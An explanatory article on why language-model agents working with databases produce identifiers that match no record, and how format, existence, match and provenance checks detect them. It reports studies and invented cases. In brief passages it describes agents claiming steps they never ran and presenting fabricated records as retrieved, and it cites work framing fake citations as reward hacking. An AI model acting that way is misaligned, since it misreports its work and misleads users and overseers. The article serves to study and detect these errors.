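# Fabricated record identifiers in language-model agents that work with real databases: how often they occur and why

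## What counts as a fabricated record identifier?

A fabricated record identifier is an order number, medical code, station code or similar string that a language model produces but that matches no record in the database it works with. Chatbots that answer from memory make this error, and so do agents, which are language models that act in steps, calling tools such as a database query and reading the results. An agent may put the invented string into a query, pass it to another program or report it to a user as fact. Researchers usually classify this as "hallucination", the general term for model output unsupported by the facts or by the model's input. Fabricated identifiers are a narrow and unusually clear case, because a database either holds a record under a given string or does not.

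Here, "fabricated" describes only how an identifier in a model's output relates to the database and to the text the model had received. It implies nothing about intent or what went on inside the model, whereas a clerk who fabricates an invoice number knows that the number is false.

### How an agent queries a database

A language model produces text and can access a database only through the software around it. A developer gives the model a list of tools, each with a name, a description and a set of parameters. To use a tool, the model writes a tool call, a structured request containing the tool's name and a value for each parameter. A program reads the call, runs the query and adds the result to the model's input. The model then writes either another call or an answer.

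In their survey *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) divide writing a tool call into two steps, choosing the tool and filling in its parameters. They also point out that an agent never observes the full state of its environment and works from a picture that it updates with each new result. With a database, that picture contains only the rows that earlier queries returned.

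The model supplies identifiers when it fills in the parameters. People refer to things by name, but a query usually needs a code. Ahmed (2026), in *Beyond Document Retrieval*, gives the example "How many open orders does Acme Corp have?" No document contains the answer, so the agent has to write a query in SQL, the standard language of relational databases. It must first work out which customer record "Acme Corp" refers to. Several customers may match the name, and two data sources may hold the same customer under different identifiers. Ahmed therefore treats matching a name to an identifier as a separate step that must finish before any query runs.

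### Identifier schemes

A record identifier is the string or number that picks out one record in a database. Organisations construct identifiers in different ways, and the scheme affects what happens when someone guesses one.

The simplest scheme is a counter. *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents* (2026) lists identifiers that agents encounter in working systems. The customer-service system Zendesk numbers its tickets in sequence. ServiceNow puts a prefix such as INC before a counter, and Jira combines a project's key with a count within that project, as in ABC-123.

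Random identifiers are at the other extreme. The best known is the UUID (universally unique identifier), a 128-bit value intended to be unique across space and time. *Universally Unique IDentifiers (UUIDs)* (Davis, Peabody and Leach, 2024), the specification published by the internet standards body IETF, requires no central registration, so any program can generate a UUID by itself. A version 4 UUID, such as f69ad989-020e-49c0-b4bb-c779ac356557, consists almost entirely of random digits. Version 7 begins with a timestamp, so identifiers created close together in time share their leading digits.

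Other codes carry meaning. In *Template-as-Ontology*, Chethan (2026) simulated an aircraft-parts plant with failure codes like BND-VOID-001, which can be read as a void in a bond followed by a running number. Anyone who has seen a few of these codes can make up another plausible one.

By contrast, SNOMED International's *SCTID representation* says that nobody can infer a concept's meaning from the digits of its number in SNOMED CT, an international vocabulary of clinical terms. The digits still have a structure. SNOMED International's *Example SNOMED CT identifiers* breaks down 100005, the lowest number a concept can have: 100 is the item number, 00 marks a concept, and 5 is the check digit. A fixed formula computes the check digit from the digits before it, so that software can recognise a mistyped number. SNOMED CT uses the Verhoeff formula, which detects more of the common typing errors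 than two other methods, according to SNOMED International's *Check digit*. Only one of the ten possible final digits is valid for any given leading digits. For example, the lowest number for a description is 100014, so 100015 cannot be valid. A number made up at random therefore fails at least nine times in ten.

Identifier schemes also differ in occupancy, the share of well-formed identifiers that belong to an existing record. If a help desk has numbered its tickets from 1 to 48,000 and deleted few, almost any guess in that range matches some customer's ticket. A version 4 UUID has 122 random bits, or about 5 × 10³⁶ possible values. A table with a billion rows uses roughly one in 5 × 10²⁷ of them, so in practice a guessed UUID won't match any record.

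### One question, five outcomes

This invented case is adapted from an experiment that Chethan ran on the simulated plant. A factory has six stations, coded S1 to S6. Riveting is S3 and bonding is S4. A user asks an agent for last week's first-pass yield at the bonding station, meaning the share of parts that passed inspection without rework. The agent has a suitable tool with a text parameter for the station. The tool's description gives the parameter's name and type but doesn't list the codes.

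The model chooses the right tool and fills in "Bonding-Station" as the station code. The program looks for rows with that code and finds none. The database returns no error because the query is valid. The agent then tells the user that no data exist for the bonding station last week, although a full week of records is stored under S4.

An identifier counts as fabricated when the model produced it, no record in the database has it, and no input supplied it. "Bonding-Station" meets all three conditions. The user wrote "the bonding station" as a description, and the model turned it into something that looks like a code. If the user had typed a nonexistent code such as S9 and the agent had passed it on, the result would also have been empty, but the mistake would have been the user's.

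The same request can go wrong in other ways, which the table sets beside the original error.

| Outcome | What the agent supplies | What the database holds |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier that never existed | "Bonding-Station" in the query | No such code, now or earlier |
| Retired identifier | "B2" in the query, the station's code before a renumbering | An entry marked inactive, or nothing if someone deleted it |
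| Garbled copy of a real identifier | "S-4" in the query, after an earlier result had listed S4 | S4, but no S-4 |
| Real but wrong identifier | "S3" in the query | The riveting station, with a full week of records |
| Fabricated record | "Inspection 5517, station S4, bond-line void, reworked" in the answer | No inspection 5517 |

Whether a retired identifier counts as fabricated depends on whether the database keeps a record of it. SNOMED CT marks old codes as inactive, so a lookup can distinguish an outdated code from an invented one. A database that deletes old rows returns the same empty result for both, so a retired identifier such as B2 meets the definition even though it was once correct. In *Profiling Hallucinations in Frontier LLMs for Entity Linking to Medical Ontologies*, Born, Kambhatla and colleagues (2026) had three language models assign SNOMED CT codes to phrases in hospital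 discharge summaries. They reported inactive codes separately from numbers that could never have existed as codes because they break the format rules.

A garbled copy of a real identifier also meets the definition, since nobody supplied the altered string, even though the correct identifier was in the model's input. In *MIRAGE-Bench*, a test of hallucination in agents, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) mention an agent that clicks on element 339 of a web page when the real identifier is a339. They suggest that the page may have misled the agent because most of the other identifiers were plain numbers. But an invented identifier can also resemble a real one without being a copy. The model in Chethan's experiment produced BOND-VOID-002 where the plant had BND-VOID-001, but it had received no list of valid codes, so it more likely composed the code from a familiar pattern.

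The model is also not always responsible for the damage. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 47,828 shell calls, which are commands to an operating system, from production sessions of the coding agent Claude Code. The agent's Bash tool altered 12.0% of the calls that carried code, escape sequences or long text. When it altered backslashes, the wrong action ran without a reported error in 80.7% of cases. Judgments based on the agent's recorded steps attributed 95.1% of the failures to the model, although the path between model and program had caused more than half. These calls were not database lookups, and such software has little to alter in a code as short as S4. A long SQL query full of quotation marks is presumably more likely to be altered.

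S3 is the wrong identifier, but it falls outside the definition because it exists. This error is harder to notice than "Bonding-Station" because the query returns a complete set of figures, all about riveting. Born and colleagues call the medical equivalent an alignment error, in which the code is valid but names a different concept from the one in the text. Guessing can cause both kinds of error, since a guessed ticket number tends to match someone else's record while a guessed UUID matches nothing.

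A fabricated record can contain a valid identifier. In the table's example, S4 is real and only the inspection is fabricated. The agent may present such a row as retrieved without having run a query. Lin and colleagues describe a broader category, "execution hallucinations", in which an agent claims to have completed a step it never carried out.

### Invented tables and mismatched identifier types

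An agent that writes its own SQL can also invent parts of the database's structure, such as a table called bonding_yield. Ahmed calls this schema hallucination. A database engine has to find every table and column that a query names before it can run the query, so an invented one normally produces an error message, which the agent can read and act on. A fabricated identifier such as "Bonding-Station" doesn't produce this error, because it is acceptable text that the engine only compares with other values.

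Using one type of identifier where the query needs another is also a separate error. Suppose the factory's maintenance system lists the bonding station under its work-centre code, WC-BOND. This code is real and refers to the right place, but it matches nothing when used in the station parameter. Ahmed gives the example of a customer who has a billing account number, a service identifier, a contract number and a network identifier, none of which can replace another in a query. The same problem occurs within a single product in Jira, where an issue has a key such as ABC-123 and a different internal number.

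Born and colleagues found that GPT-5.2, one of the models they tested, tended to answer with codes from other medical vocabularies even when instructed to use SNOMED CT. One of these was LOINC, which covers laboratory tests and other observations. For the abbreviation MCV, the average volume of a red blood cell, the model gave 787-2, a correct LOINC code for that measurement. It also gave 33728-7, which stands for the largest dimension of a tumour.

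How a study defines a fabricated identifier affects the rate it reports. Born and colleagues counted a code as hallucinated if the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT did not contain it. By that rule, 787-2 is a hallucination, even though it exists and names the right test. The rule also counts valid codes from foreign or corporate extensions of SNOMED CT as hallucinations if the US release lacks them. All three models mixed in codes from several extensions, including one that belongs to the UK's National Health Service.

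### Published classifications

Existing classifications of agent errors mostly divide the field along other lines. Zhang and colleagues sort unfaithful actions by the part of the model's input with which they conflict:

- task instructions, when the agent breaks a constraint or acts on wishes that the user never stated
- interaction history, when it repeats finished steps or ignores earlier results
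- environment observations, when it clicks a button that is not there or assumes a change that has not happened

In one of their cases of the last kind, an agent had to message two colleagues in turn about their passwords. The switch to the second conversation failed, and the screen still showed the first. The agent carried on as though the switch had worked and sent the second colleague's message to the first colleague.

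The query for "Bonding-Station" could fall under any of the three headings. If the agent had listed the stations ten steps earlier, the query would conflict with its interaction history. If it had just received the list, the query would conflict with the current observation. In the example, the agent never received a list, so nothing in its input contradicts the string. The closest heading is unfaithfulness to the task instructions, because the agent filled a gap in the request with a value it made up.

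Zhang and colleagues also separate hallucinated actions from wrong ones. They count every hallucinated action as wrong, but a wrong action may instead come from missing domain knowledge, poor planning or the loss of earlier steps from the model's limited input. A query for S3 would be hallucinated if the model had misread a list of stations, but wrong and not hallucinated if it had confused bonding with riveting. Telling these apart takes judgement, and the benchmark uses a second language model, o4-mini, to do it. Its verdicts matched human ones in 76% of a sample of 160 cases. Checking whether a station code exists is simpler, because it takes only a lookup. The benchmark also leaves out cases like 339 for a339, because their triggers were too ambiguous to reproduce systematically, so it provides little evidence about garbled identifiers.

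Ahmed's failure table is closer to the subject, since it concerns agents that query structured enterprise data. Its five entries are schema hallucination, identifier confusion (Ahmed's name for the mismatch of types), wrong joins, authorization leakage and silent data subsets. In a wrong join, a query links two tables through columns that do not correspond. Authorization leakage means that an answer reveals something about data the user is not allowed to see, and a silent data subset is a plausible result with rows missing. Ahmed derived the list from an analysis of system designs and gives no frequencies. The table has no separate entry for identifiers that never existed. The bonding-station query most resembles a silent data subset, because neither produces an error and Ahmed names a missing identifier mapping among the causes of incomplete results.

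Two other schemes do cover it. Lin and colleagues use "tool calling hallucinations" for incorrect, omitted and fabricated parameter values, which puts S3 and "Bonding-Station" in the same class. Chethan's "tool-parameter fabrication" covers only well-formed identifiers that do not exist in the database. It fits "Bonding-Station" exactly but does not cover fabricated records, which can appear in an agent's answer without passing through a tool parameter.

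## How does a lookup show that an identifier was invented?

An empty result for "Bonding-Station" shows only that the table has no row with that code. The model might have made the code up, but the user might also have typed it, or the table might be an old copy. If a model makes up an order number, the database may still return a complete order that belongs to somebody else, so a successful query doesn't show that the model had the right number.

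Four checks separate these cases. A format check tests whether the string follows its scheme's rules, and an existence check looks it up in the database. A match check compares the record found with the one the user wanted. A provenance check searches the run's log for a place where the agent could have read the identifier.

An imaginary online shop gives each order a seven-digit number. A customer, Ms Ortiz, asks the shop's support agent whether her jacket has shipped but doesn't give the order number. The agent should find the number by searching her account and then query that order, but it may instead write a number that it never read anywhere.

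### Format check

A format check needs only the scheme's rules, such as length, permitted characters and any fixed prefix, so a program can run it without contacting the database. In the shop, "ORD-48291" fails because it contains letters. In a version 4 UUID, the third group of characters must start with 4 and the fourth with 8, 9, a or b. About one in 64 random strings of 32 hexadecimal digits meets both conditions.

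A check digit makes the test stricter. Suppose the shop adds an eighth digit, which it computes with the Luhn formula, the one on payment cards. For order 4829173 the calculation runs as follows:

1. Starting from the right, double every second digit, beginning with the last. Here 3, 1, 2 and 4 become 6, 2, 4 and 8. If a doubled digit exceeds 9, subtract 9 from it.
2. Add the results to the digits left alone, which are 7, 9 and 8. The total is 44.
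3. Choose the check digit that raises the total to a multiple of ten. Here it is 6, so the full number is 48291736.

Anyone who receives the number can check it by repeating the sum. A single mistyped digit always changes the total by an amount that is not a multiple of ten, so the check detects it. The check also detects a swap of two neighbouring digits, unless they are 0 and 9. The Verhoeff formula in SNOMED CT detects that swap as well.

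The check digit stops about nine in ten made-up numbers before any lookup, as it does with SNOMED CT numbers. This estimate assumes the model picks the last digit without regard to the formula. It doesn't hold if the model copies a valid number from its training data or from an example in its instructions, because such a number always passes the check.

Invented identifiers can also have the correct format. İlter (2026), in *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*, checked the reference lists of 50 survey papers about language models. Some references to publications that do not exist had a DOI (digital object identifier, the standard code for a publication) with the right structure and the right publisher's prefix for the journal or conference they named. A format check would accept such a DOI. It can also reject a genuine identifier if the organisation has changed its scheme and the program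 includes only the new rules. The factory's old station code B2 would fail for that reason.

### Existence check

An existence check requires access to the version of the database that the agent was supposed to use, preferably with retired entries included. It catches every identifier that matches no record, but it misses an invented identifier that happens to match a different record. How often this happens depends on the share of possible identifiers that are assigned to records.

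A scheme has *N* well-formed identifiers, of which *n* belong to existing records, so its occupancy is *d* = *n*/*N*. If an agent is equally likely to invent any well-formed identifier, an invented one matches an existing record with probability *d*, and the existence check catches a share of 1 − *d*.

The shop's seven-digit order numbers run from 1,000,000 to 9,999,999, so there are 9 million possible numbers. If 4 million are in use, *d*, the share of valid numbers in use, is 0.44. An existence check catches 56% of invented numbers, and the other 44% lead to another customer's order. Adding a check digit leaves *d* unchanged, because 9 million of the 90 million eight-digit numbers are valid and 4 million of those are in use. But nine in ten guesses now fail the check-digit test before they reach the database.

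The table shows lookup results for 1,000 invented identifiers under three schemes. The figures are illustrative and assume that the order numbers are random digits and the UUIDs are well-formed guesses.

| Scheme | Fail the format check | Fail the existence check | Hit another record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-digit order number, 4 million in use | 0 | 556 | 444 |
| The same with a check digit | 900 | 56 | 44 |
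| Version 4 UUID, a billion rows | 0 | 1,000 | practically none |

However, invented identifiers are rarely spread evenly across the possible values. In general, the share that match a record is the sum of the model's probabilities of producing each identifier in use. If the shop has issued its numbers in sequence, the 4 million orders fill the range from 1,000,000 to 4,999,999, so a guess matches an order exactly when it begins with 1, 2, 3 or 4. If a model begins 80% of its guesses with one of those digits, 80% of them will pass the existence check. A guess is also likely to match an order if it is close to recent order numbers that the model has seen in earlier results.

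Occupancy also affects how published rates should be read. Counting only failed lookups detects a share 1 − *d* of the invented identifiers. If 5% of an agent's order numbers fail the lookup and *d* is 0.44, the true share of invented numbers is 5% divided by 0.56, or about 9%. Out of 10,000 numbers, about 900 would be invented, of which 500 would fail the lookup and about 400 would be among the 9,500 that passed. With UUIDs, the observed and true shares are practically the same.

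### Match check

To catch those 400, the match check needs at least one fact about the intended record that doesn't come from the identifier, such as a name, a date or an account. If the agent looks up order 3107654 for Ms Ortiz and the order belongs to a Mr Lind, comparing it with her account exposes the error. Knowing only that the order contains a jacket gives a weaker check, because thousands of orders do.

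In biology, the errors that only this comparison exposes can outnumber the dead identifiers. *PRAXIS* (Ma, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of research agents that validate identifiers before using them. The researchers had Claude Opus 4.7 write structured case files without tools, then used software to extract the identifiers and look them up in live databases, including ChEMBL for drug-like molecules, UniProt for proteins and Crossref for publications. The software also tested whether each object fitted the task.

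In the drug cases, 13 of 30 compound records contained an error, but only three of the errors were identifiers that led nowhere (two DOIs and one ChEMBL number). In six records, the ChEMBL number was wrong or the molecule was in the wrong tautomeric form, with a hydrogen atom in a different place. Four more had a discrepancy in stereochemistry, the arrangement of a molecule's atoms in space. Ma and colleagues calculate that without validation, 33.3% of the 30 cases would have gone forward with a wrong or doubtful object, which corresponds to those ten records. The 43.3% error rate therefore includes more than fabricated identifiers. The sample is also small, and the rate varies by field: the same model made errors in three of ten cases on cryo-electron microscopy, and in none of the ten cases each on proteins, gene editing and omics (the large-scale analysis of genes and their products).

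A chemistry system shows that an input can be valid without being the right one. In *El Agente Gráfico* (Bai, Aldossary and colleagues, 2026), the model fills in a structured input for each calculation, and the software validates it before the calculation runs. The checks on molecules include whether the electric charge and electron spins are physically possible. In an exercise on ring-shaped molecules, GPT-4.1 frequently generated cycloalkenes although the task asked for cycloalkanes. The two differ by a double bond, but both are possible molecules, so a test of charge and spin gives no reason to reject either. Only a comparison with the request reveals the mistake. The error did not occur in the runs with GPT-5 and its successors.

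Even an identifier that the agent has just read in the database can fail a match check. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) analysed failed conversations from τ²-Bench, a test in which agents handle airline and retail customers. In one conversation, a customer wanted to exchange a pair of earbuds, and the correct replacement was item 1646531091. The agent instead offered and prepared to order item 8555936349. It had not made up this number, which belonged to a real product in the wider catalogue.

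#### Facts attached to the wrong record

The comparison has to continue after the agent has found the right record, because the agent may still describe it wrongly. Zhu, Guo and Dong (2026), in *Phantom Merge*, studied agents that examine several records, choose one and report on it. A phantom merge occurs when the agent makes a claim about the chosen record that the record doesn't support, in one of three ways:

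- The fact belongs to another record that the agent saw.
- The fact comes from the user's own wishes. A customer asks for a waterproof jacket, for example, and the agent calls its choice waterproof although the listing doesn't mention it.
- The claim contradicts a value in the chosen record, and neither of the other explanations applies.

Zhu and colleagues leave out claims that have no traceable source and contradict nothing, which they class as pure hallucination.

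Zhu and colleagues tested four open-weight models in simulated retail, airline, telecom and shopping tasks, and counted the runs with at least one phantom merge. The share of such runs ranged from 0.4% for Gemma 4 31B in retail to 54.1% for Qwen3-32B in telecom. Every phantom merge by Qwen3-32B in telecom used a fact from another real record. The shopping rates, from 26.8% to 46.8%, are weak evidence of how often these errors normally occur, because the researchers used a set of runs enriched with them.

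A run could complete its task correctly and still contain a phantom merge. Qwen succeeded in only 4.1% of its 1,000 telecom runs, and 17.1% of those successes, about seven runs, contained one. Every identifier in such an answer may be real, and every fact may appear somewhere in the database. A check that compares only the customer's name would pass it, so the check has to compare each stated value with the same field of the chosen record.

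#### Choosing what to compare

Some fabricated references look right in the fields that a program compares. İlter found 13 fabricated references and calls nine of them chimeric because they combined parts of real publications into one that does not exist. Two of the nine gave the correct identifier on the preprint server arXiv for the work they distorted. One of these had the identifier of a well-known paper on a method called Self-Refine, but with invented authors and the words "with GPT-4" added to the title. A lookup of that identifier finds a paper on the right subject, which seems to confirm the reference.

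İlter's automated author comparison flagged only two of these nine cases, and he identified the rest by reading the entries. Automated comparison is difficult partly because the program first has to find the right record, and an altered title can prevent that.

### Provenance check

A provenance check searches the log, not the database. It looks for the identifier in the user's input and in tool results from before the agent first used it. If the agent writes 3107654 and neither Ms Ortiz nor any tool had supplied that number, the agent guessed it, even if the order exists and happens to be hers. The check therefore works at any level of occupancy. It also exposes a fabricated record, because a row that the agent presents as retrieved should appear in a tool result.

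The check requires a complete log with the original inputs and results, because a summary may omit the identifier. The search should also ignore harmless differences in spacing or punctuation, or it will report a correct copy as an invention.

A search for an identifier in the model's input has to exclude sample values, such as those in tool descriptions, because models sometimes use them as real data. *Beyond IVR* (Balaji, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) introduced JourneyBench, a test for customer-service agents. In one loan application, the user gave a credit score of 720, but an agent running on GPT-4o reported 700, the example in the tool's description. A search of the model's entire input would find 700 and count it as legitimate. The same could happen with an order number, since tool descriptions and help messages often show a sample such as ORD123456789.

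The search can also find the string in the wrong place. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) showed this with numerical results in papers written by AI research agents, in *Beyond fabrication*. They labelled 256 numerical claims from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers existed in the agent's files but came from a different experiment, measure or run. A test that only checked whether a value appeared anywhere in the files accepted between 87% and 95% of these misattributed numbers.

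An order number is more distinctive than a result such as 0.84, so it is less likely to appear in a log by coincidence. But an agent looking for Ms Ortiz's order number can still copy Mr Lind's from the row above. Finding the number in the log shows that the agent didn't invent it, but not that it chose the right one.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a stricter program that also scores whether the surrounding text points to the right source. It compares each claim with similar but false values to guard against chance agreement. Human annotators judged 78 of the 85 claims it certified to be traceable. But the program certified only 23% of all claims, and the annotators could still trace 57% of the uncertified claims in one sample and 72% in the other.

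A failed provenance check shows only that the identifier came from outside the run's recorded inputs. The identifier may still be correct, because an agent can build one from a documented rule or know a public code from its training, as GPT-5.2 apparently did with the LOINC code 787-2.

### The four checks in sequence

It makes sense to run the format check first, because it is cheap and saves a lookup. The provenance search should run whatever the other checks find, since an identifier counts as fabricated only if no input supplied it. In pseudocode:

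```
function check(id, expected, log):
    supplied = id occurs in the user's input or an earlier tool result

    if id breaks the rules of the scheme:          # format
        return "malformed", supplied

    reply = database.find(id)
    if reply is an error or a timeout:
        return "not checked", supplied
    if reply is empty:                             # existence
        return "no such record", supplied

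    if expected is empty:
        return "nothing to compare", supplied
    if reply contradicts expected:                 # match
        return "wrong record", supplied

    return "consistent", supplied                  # provenance
```

`expected` holds the facts known about the intended record, and `supplied` is the result of the provenance check. The function returns a verdict on the identifier, along with the identifier's origin. The next table shows its results for the shop's eight-digit numbers. The number 71530422 has a valid check digit but matches no order, and 31076540 belongs to Mr Lind.

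| What the agent did | Format | Existence | Match | Provenance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made up 48291735 | Fails | Not run | Not run | Fails |
| Made up 71530422 | Passes | Fails | Not run | Fails |
| Passed on 71530422, which Ms Ortiz had typed | Passes | Fails | Not run | Passes |
| Made up 31076540 for Ms Ortiz | Passes | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| Copied 31076540 from the wrong row of a result | Passes | Passes | Fails | Passes |
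| Made up 31076540 for a caller who gave no details | Passes | Passes | Nothing to compare | Fails |

Only the first two numbers are fabricated identifiers. When the agent makes up 31076540, the identifier is real but wrong, and the log is the only evidence that the agent guessed it instead of misreading a row. The provenance check is also the only check that detects a problem in the case of the caller who gave no details.

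### Identifiers supplied by simulated users

Tests of customer-service agents often replace the customer with a second language model. A script specifies what this simulated user should ask for and which personal details it has. If the simulated user makes up a detail, the agent may pass it on, and the error looks like the agent's.

In JourneyBench, GPT-4o plays the customer and sometimes invents values that its script doesn't contain, although its instructions forbid this. Balaji and colleagues print a conversation in which the agent asks for an order number and a payment method. The simulated customer gives the number AB123C4567D and, after a second request, chooses to pay by credit card. The script contained no payment method, so the conversation should have stopped there. Balaji and colleagues identify only the payment method as invented, but a simulated user that fills one gap in its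 script could fill a missing order number in the same way.

In JourneyBench, an existence check could not expose an order number that the simulated user invented, because the benchmark's tools return prepared answers instead of searching a real database. These answers keep the conversation on its planned path, and in this case the order-validation tool reported that the order was valid. The agent's log wouldn't reveal the invention either, because it correctly lists the user as the source. Finding it requires checking the number against the simulated user's script.

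Kantharuban and Mueller found related errors in τ²-Bench, including simulated users that took on the wrong identity or gave fabricated credentials. In one airline conversation, the agent listed a gift card numbered 8190333, and the simulated user chose it but wrote 81903333, adding a digit. The simulated user also named one of the customer's real reservations, 5RJ7UH, and then said it was the wrong one. Kantharuban and Mueller attributed the failure to the simulator because the agent had followed its instructions.

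The choice of simulator strongly affects how often this kind of problem arises. When people played the customer, Kantharuban and Mueller attributed 21% of the failed conversations to the user. With simulated users, the share ranged from 9% to 94%, depending on the model and the method of simulation. These figures cover every kind of user error, such as ending the conversation too early, with no separate rate for invented identifiers. Because the user may be at fault, an evaluator can attribute a bad identifier to the agent only after tracing where it entered the conversation.

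### False alarms

A lookup can also fail for an identifier that is perfectly genuine. Four causes are common in working systems:

- **Stale copy.** Many organisations run their checks on a copy of the database, which may lag behind by minutes or months. An order placed this morning is then missing.
- **Missing permission.** Some databases hide rows that an account may not see and return an empty result, exactly as if the rows did not exist. Some web services also answer "not found" to avoid confirming that a private record exists.
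- **Formatting.** A spreadsheet may strip the leading zeros from 00481516, or a program may compare a number with a piece of text.
- **Outage.** A server may be down or may refuse further requests, and a careless program records the error as "no result".

One safeguard is to look up an identifier that is known to exist, using the same account and software. If that lookup also fails, the check is faulty.

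False alarms matter most when invented identifiers are rare. Suppose that 14 in every 10,000 identifiers are invented, and that lookups wrongly fail for 1% of genuine ones. Lookups would then fail for the 14 invented identifiers and about 100 genuine ones, so only about one in eight failed lookups would involve an invented identifier.

İlter ran into this problem with his own work. In January 2026 he reported that 17.0% of the citations in his 50 survey papers led to no existing publication. In November he published a correction that put the share of fabricated references at 0.144%, or 13 of the 9,012 he could check. Four references remained undecided, and counting all four as fabricated would raise the rate only to 0.189%.

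Most of the difference came from how the first audit extracted the references. It took them from PDF files, in which spaces between words often disappear. When they did, its search pattern included the text after a DOI, which turned a working identifier into a dead one. İlter traced 731 of the 939 supposed phantoms to an entry in the papers' source files. Of these, 652 led to the cited work, and none was fabricated. The first audit also extracted no citations from 16 of the papers, and so missed nine of the 13 real fabrications.

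For the second audit, İlter read the bibliographies from the source files and looked up each reference in several databases. If a reference was unconfirmed and any of its lookups had failed to complete, he recorded it as "not checked" rather than non-existent. The automated check was still inaccurate. Only five of the 49 references it marked as likely fabrications were fabricated, and it classed the other eight fabrications as partial matches because their titles resembled real ones. İlter settled the doubtful cases by hand, with an AI assistant preparing the verdicts. Of the 326 references he reviewed, 19 were real works that the databases did not list.

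*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026), a study of citations generated by open-weight language models, had a similar problem with incomplete coverage. Academic databases don't cover American court decisions, so Naboulsi checked those in CourtListener, a legal database, and recorded unmatched cases as "unverifiable" so that obscure but genuine decisions would not count as inventions. On a sample of 50 citations, the database checks agreed with hand-assigned labels only 46% of the time, although 88% of the citations were real. The checks could not distinguish nonexistent works from works missing from the databases.

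Naboulsi therefore passed the doubtful citations to a language model that could search the web, which raised the agreement to 96%. In a later round, this second judge still left 188 citations undecided, and its output for 45 of them included a note that a website had refused access. More pages may have been blocked, because the output didn't always include such a note.

### Dead identifiers and real works

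A citation contains an identifier and a description of the work, and either can be wrong on its own. Under Naboulsi's rules, a citation with a dead DOI still counts as real if the remaining details identify exactly one existing work. A citation counts as fabricated if its DOI leads to a different publication, or if it combines a real title with another real work's authors. A wrong year or venue counts as an ordinary error.

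These labels describe the whole citation, and the identifier alone can get the opposite label. If a model makes up a DOI that leads nowhere, the identifier is fabricated even when the cited paper exists. A DOI that leads to a different paper is real but wrong, although Naboulsi would call the citation fabricated. If the cited work exists, İlter records a metadata error whether the identifier is dead or belongs to another publication.

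The second kind of mistake appears to be common. Naboulsi had the web-searching judge re-examine 6,852 citations that the databases had confirmed as real, and it rejected 26.8% of them as fabricated. The exact share is uncertain, because in a hand-checked sample the judge was right about only 48 of the 60 citations it called fabricated. But Naboulsi also inspected 20 database-confirmed citations himself and found eight fabrications. He suggests that real identifiers attached to the wrong works may explain part of the problem, though he hasn't established this. Counting only dead identifiers would leave such citations out, while Naboulsi's rules would include them and exclude some of the dead ones.

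## How often do models invent identifiers when they answer from memory?

A model without access to the database can only copy an identifier from its input or produce one from what it learned in training. Its error rate is the baseline for judging how much database access helps. In the most detailed recent test, which used the medical vocabulary SNOMED CT, 11% to 19% of the codes that three models wrote did not exist. Counting each different code only once raises the range to between 19% and 55%, so a rate is hard to interpret without knowing how the codes were counted.

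### Units of counting

A run is everything an agent does for one task. It consists of turns, and each turn includes one reply to the user and the tool calls leading up to it. A call may contain one or more identifiers.

Suppose the online shop's support agent handles 100 conversations, each with three turns and ten order lookups. It makes up the order number in 20 of the 1,000 lookups. These 20 lookups occur in 12 turns across five conversations. The agent uses some invented numbers more than once, so of the 100 different order numbers in the log, eight are invented.

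| Unit | Affected | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier or call (one number per call) | 20 of 1,000 | 2% |
| Distinct identifier | 8 of 100 | 8% |
| Turn | 12 of 300 | 4% |
| Run | 5 of 100 | 5% |

The rate per run is the one that tells the shop how many conversations went wrong. To estimate it from the rate per call, one has to assume something about how errors are distributed. If each call goes wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *n* calls in a run are right with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance of at least one invented identifier is therefore

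1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

At 2% per call, a run of 30 calls has a chance of 1 − 0.98^30, or about 45%.

Real errors tend to cluster, which makes the formula overstate the share of runs affected. For the shop's ten-call conversations it predicts 18%, but the share in the log is 5%. *Optimizing GPT-5 for Operation-Procedure-Code-Extraction from Operative Reports in Meningioma Surgery* (Lehmann, Wilhelmy and colleagues, 2026) found similar clustering when GPT-5 assigned German billing codes to 100 reports on brain tumour operations. The test had five versions, one without background material and four with different sets of it. Across all five, GPT-5 wrote 18.8 non-existent codes per 100 reports, but only 6.2% of the reports had any, with an average of three in each affected report. If the errors had been independent, about 17% of the reports would have had at least one. Some of the clustering comes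 from pooling the five versions, because GPT-5 made far more errors without background material than with coding rules or examples.

Repeating one task many times doesn't give independent observations either. *When Stability Fails* (Riasat, 2026) gave three models the same table of gene measurements ten times and told them to select genes only from that table. In a ranking task, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 named no genes missing from the table, while Claude Opus 4.5 named 20 per run. The same false entries recurred from run to run, so the ten runs amount to little more than one observation. The table was in the prompt, so this didn't test memory. The result may also be due to a fault in the set-up, because Claude's answers had nothing in common with the correct ones in any of the selection tasks, and it returned the same genes when told to rank them by two different criteria. Riasat doesn't explain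 why.

### SNOMED CT codes from memory

The SNOMED CT figures come from Born and colleagues, who tested GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their data set has 272 hospital discharge summaries, of which they used 68 for testing. The models worked in four settings:

- With supplied phrases, the model received the summary and the exact position of each phrase to code, in batches of 50.
- In the end-to-end setting, it received only the summary. It had to find the medical phrases, give their character positions and code them.
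- The mention setting was similar, but the model quoted each phrase and said which occurrence it meant, so it didn't have to count characters.
- In the retrieval setting, the model found the phrases, a search program proposed five codes for each, and the model chose one.

In the first three settings, the codes had to come from memory. The table gives the share of codes that were not in the March 2025 US release of SNOMED CT, first among all codes and then among distinct codes.

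| Model | Supplied phrases | End-to-end | Mention | Retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14.3% / 38.2% | 12.2% / 19.5% | 13.6% / 28.3% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 13.6% / 34.5% | 13.6% / 42.2% | 10.9% / 24.9% | 0.003% / 0.02% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% / 52.5% | 18.8% / 55.0% | 17.8% / 34.5% | 0.003% / 0.02% |

The second figure is higher because real codes recur more often than invented ones. If a model writes the correct code for hypertension 90 times and ten different invented codes once each, 10% of the codes it writes don't exist, but 91% of the distinct codes don't. A few invented codes recurred often in the models' answers, but most appeared only a few times.

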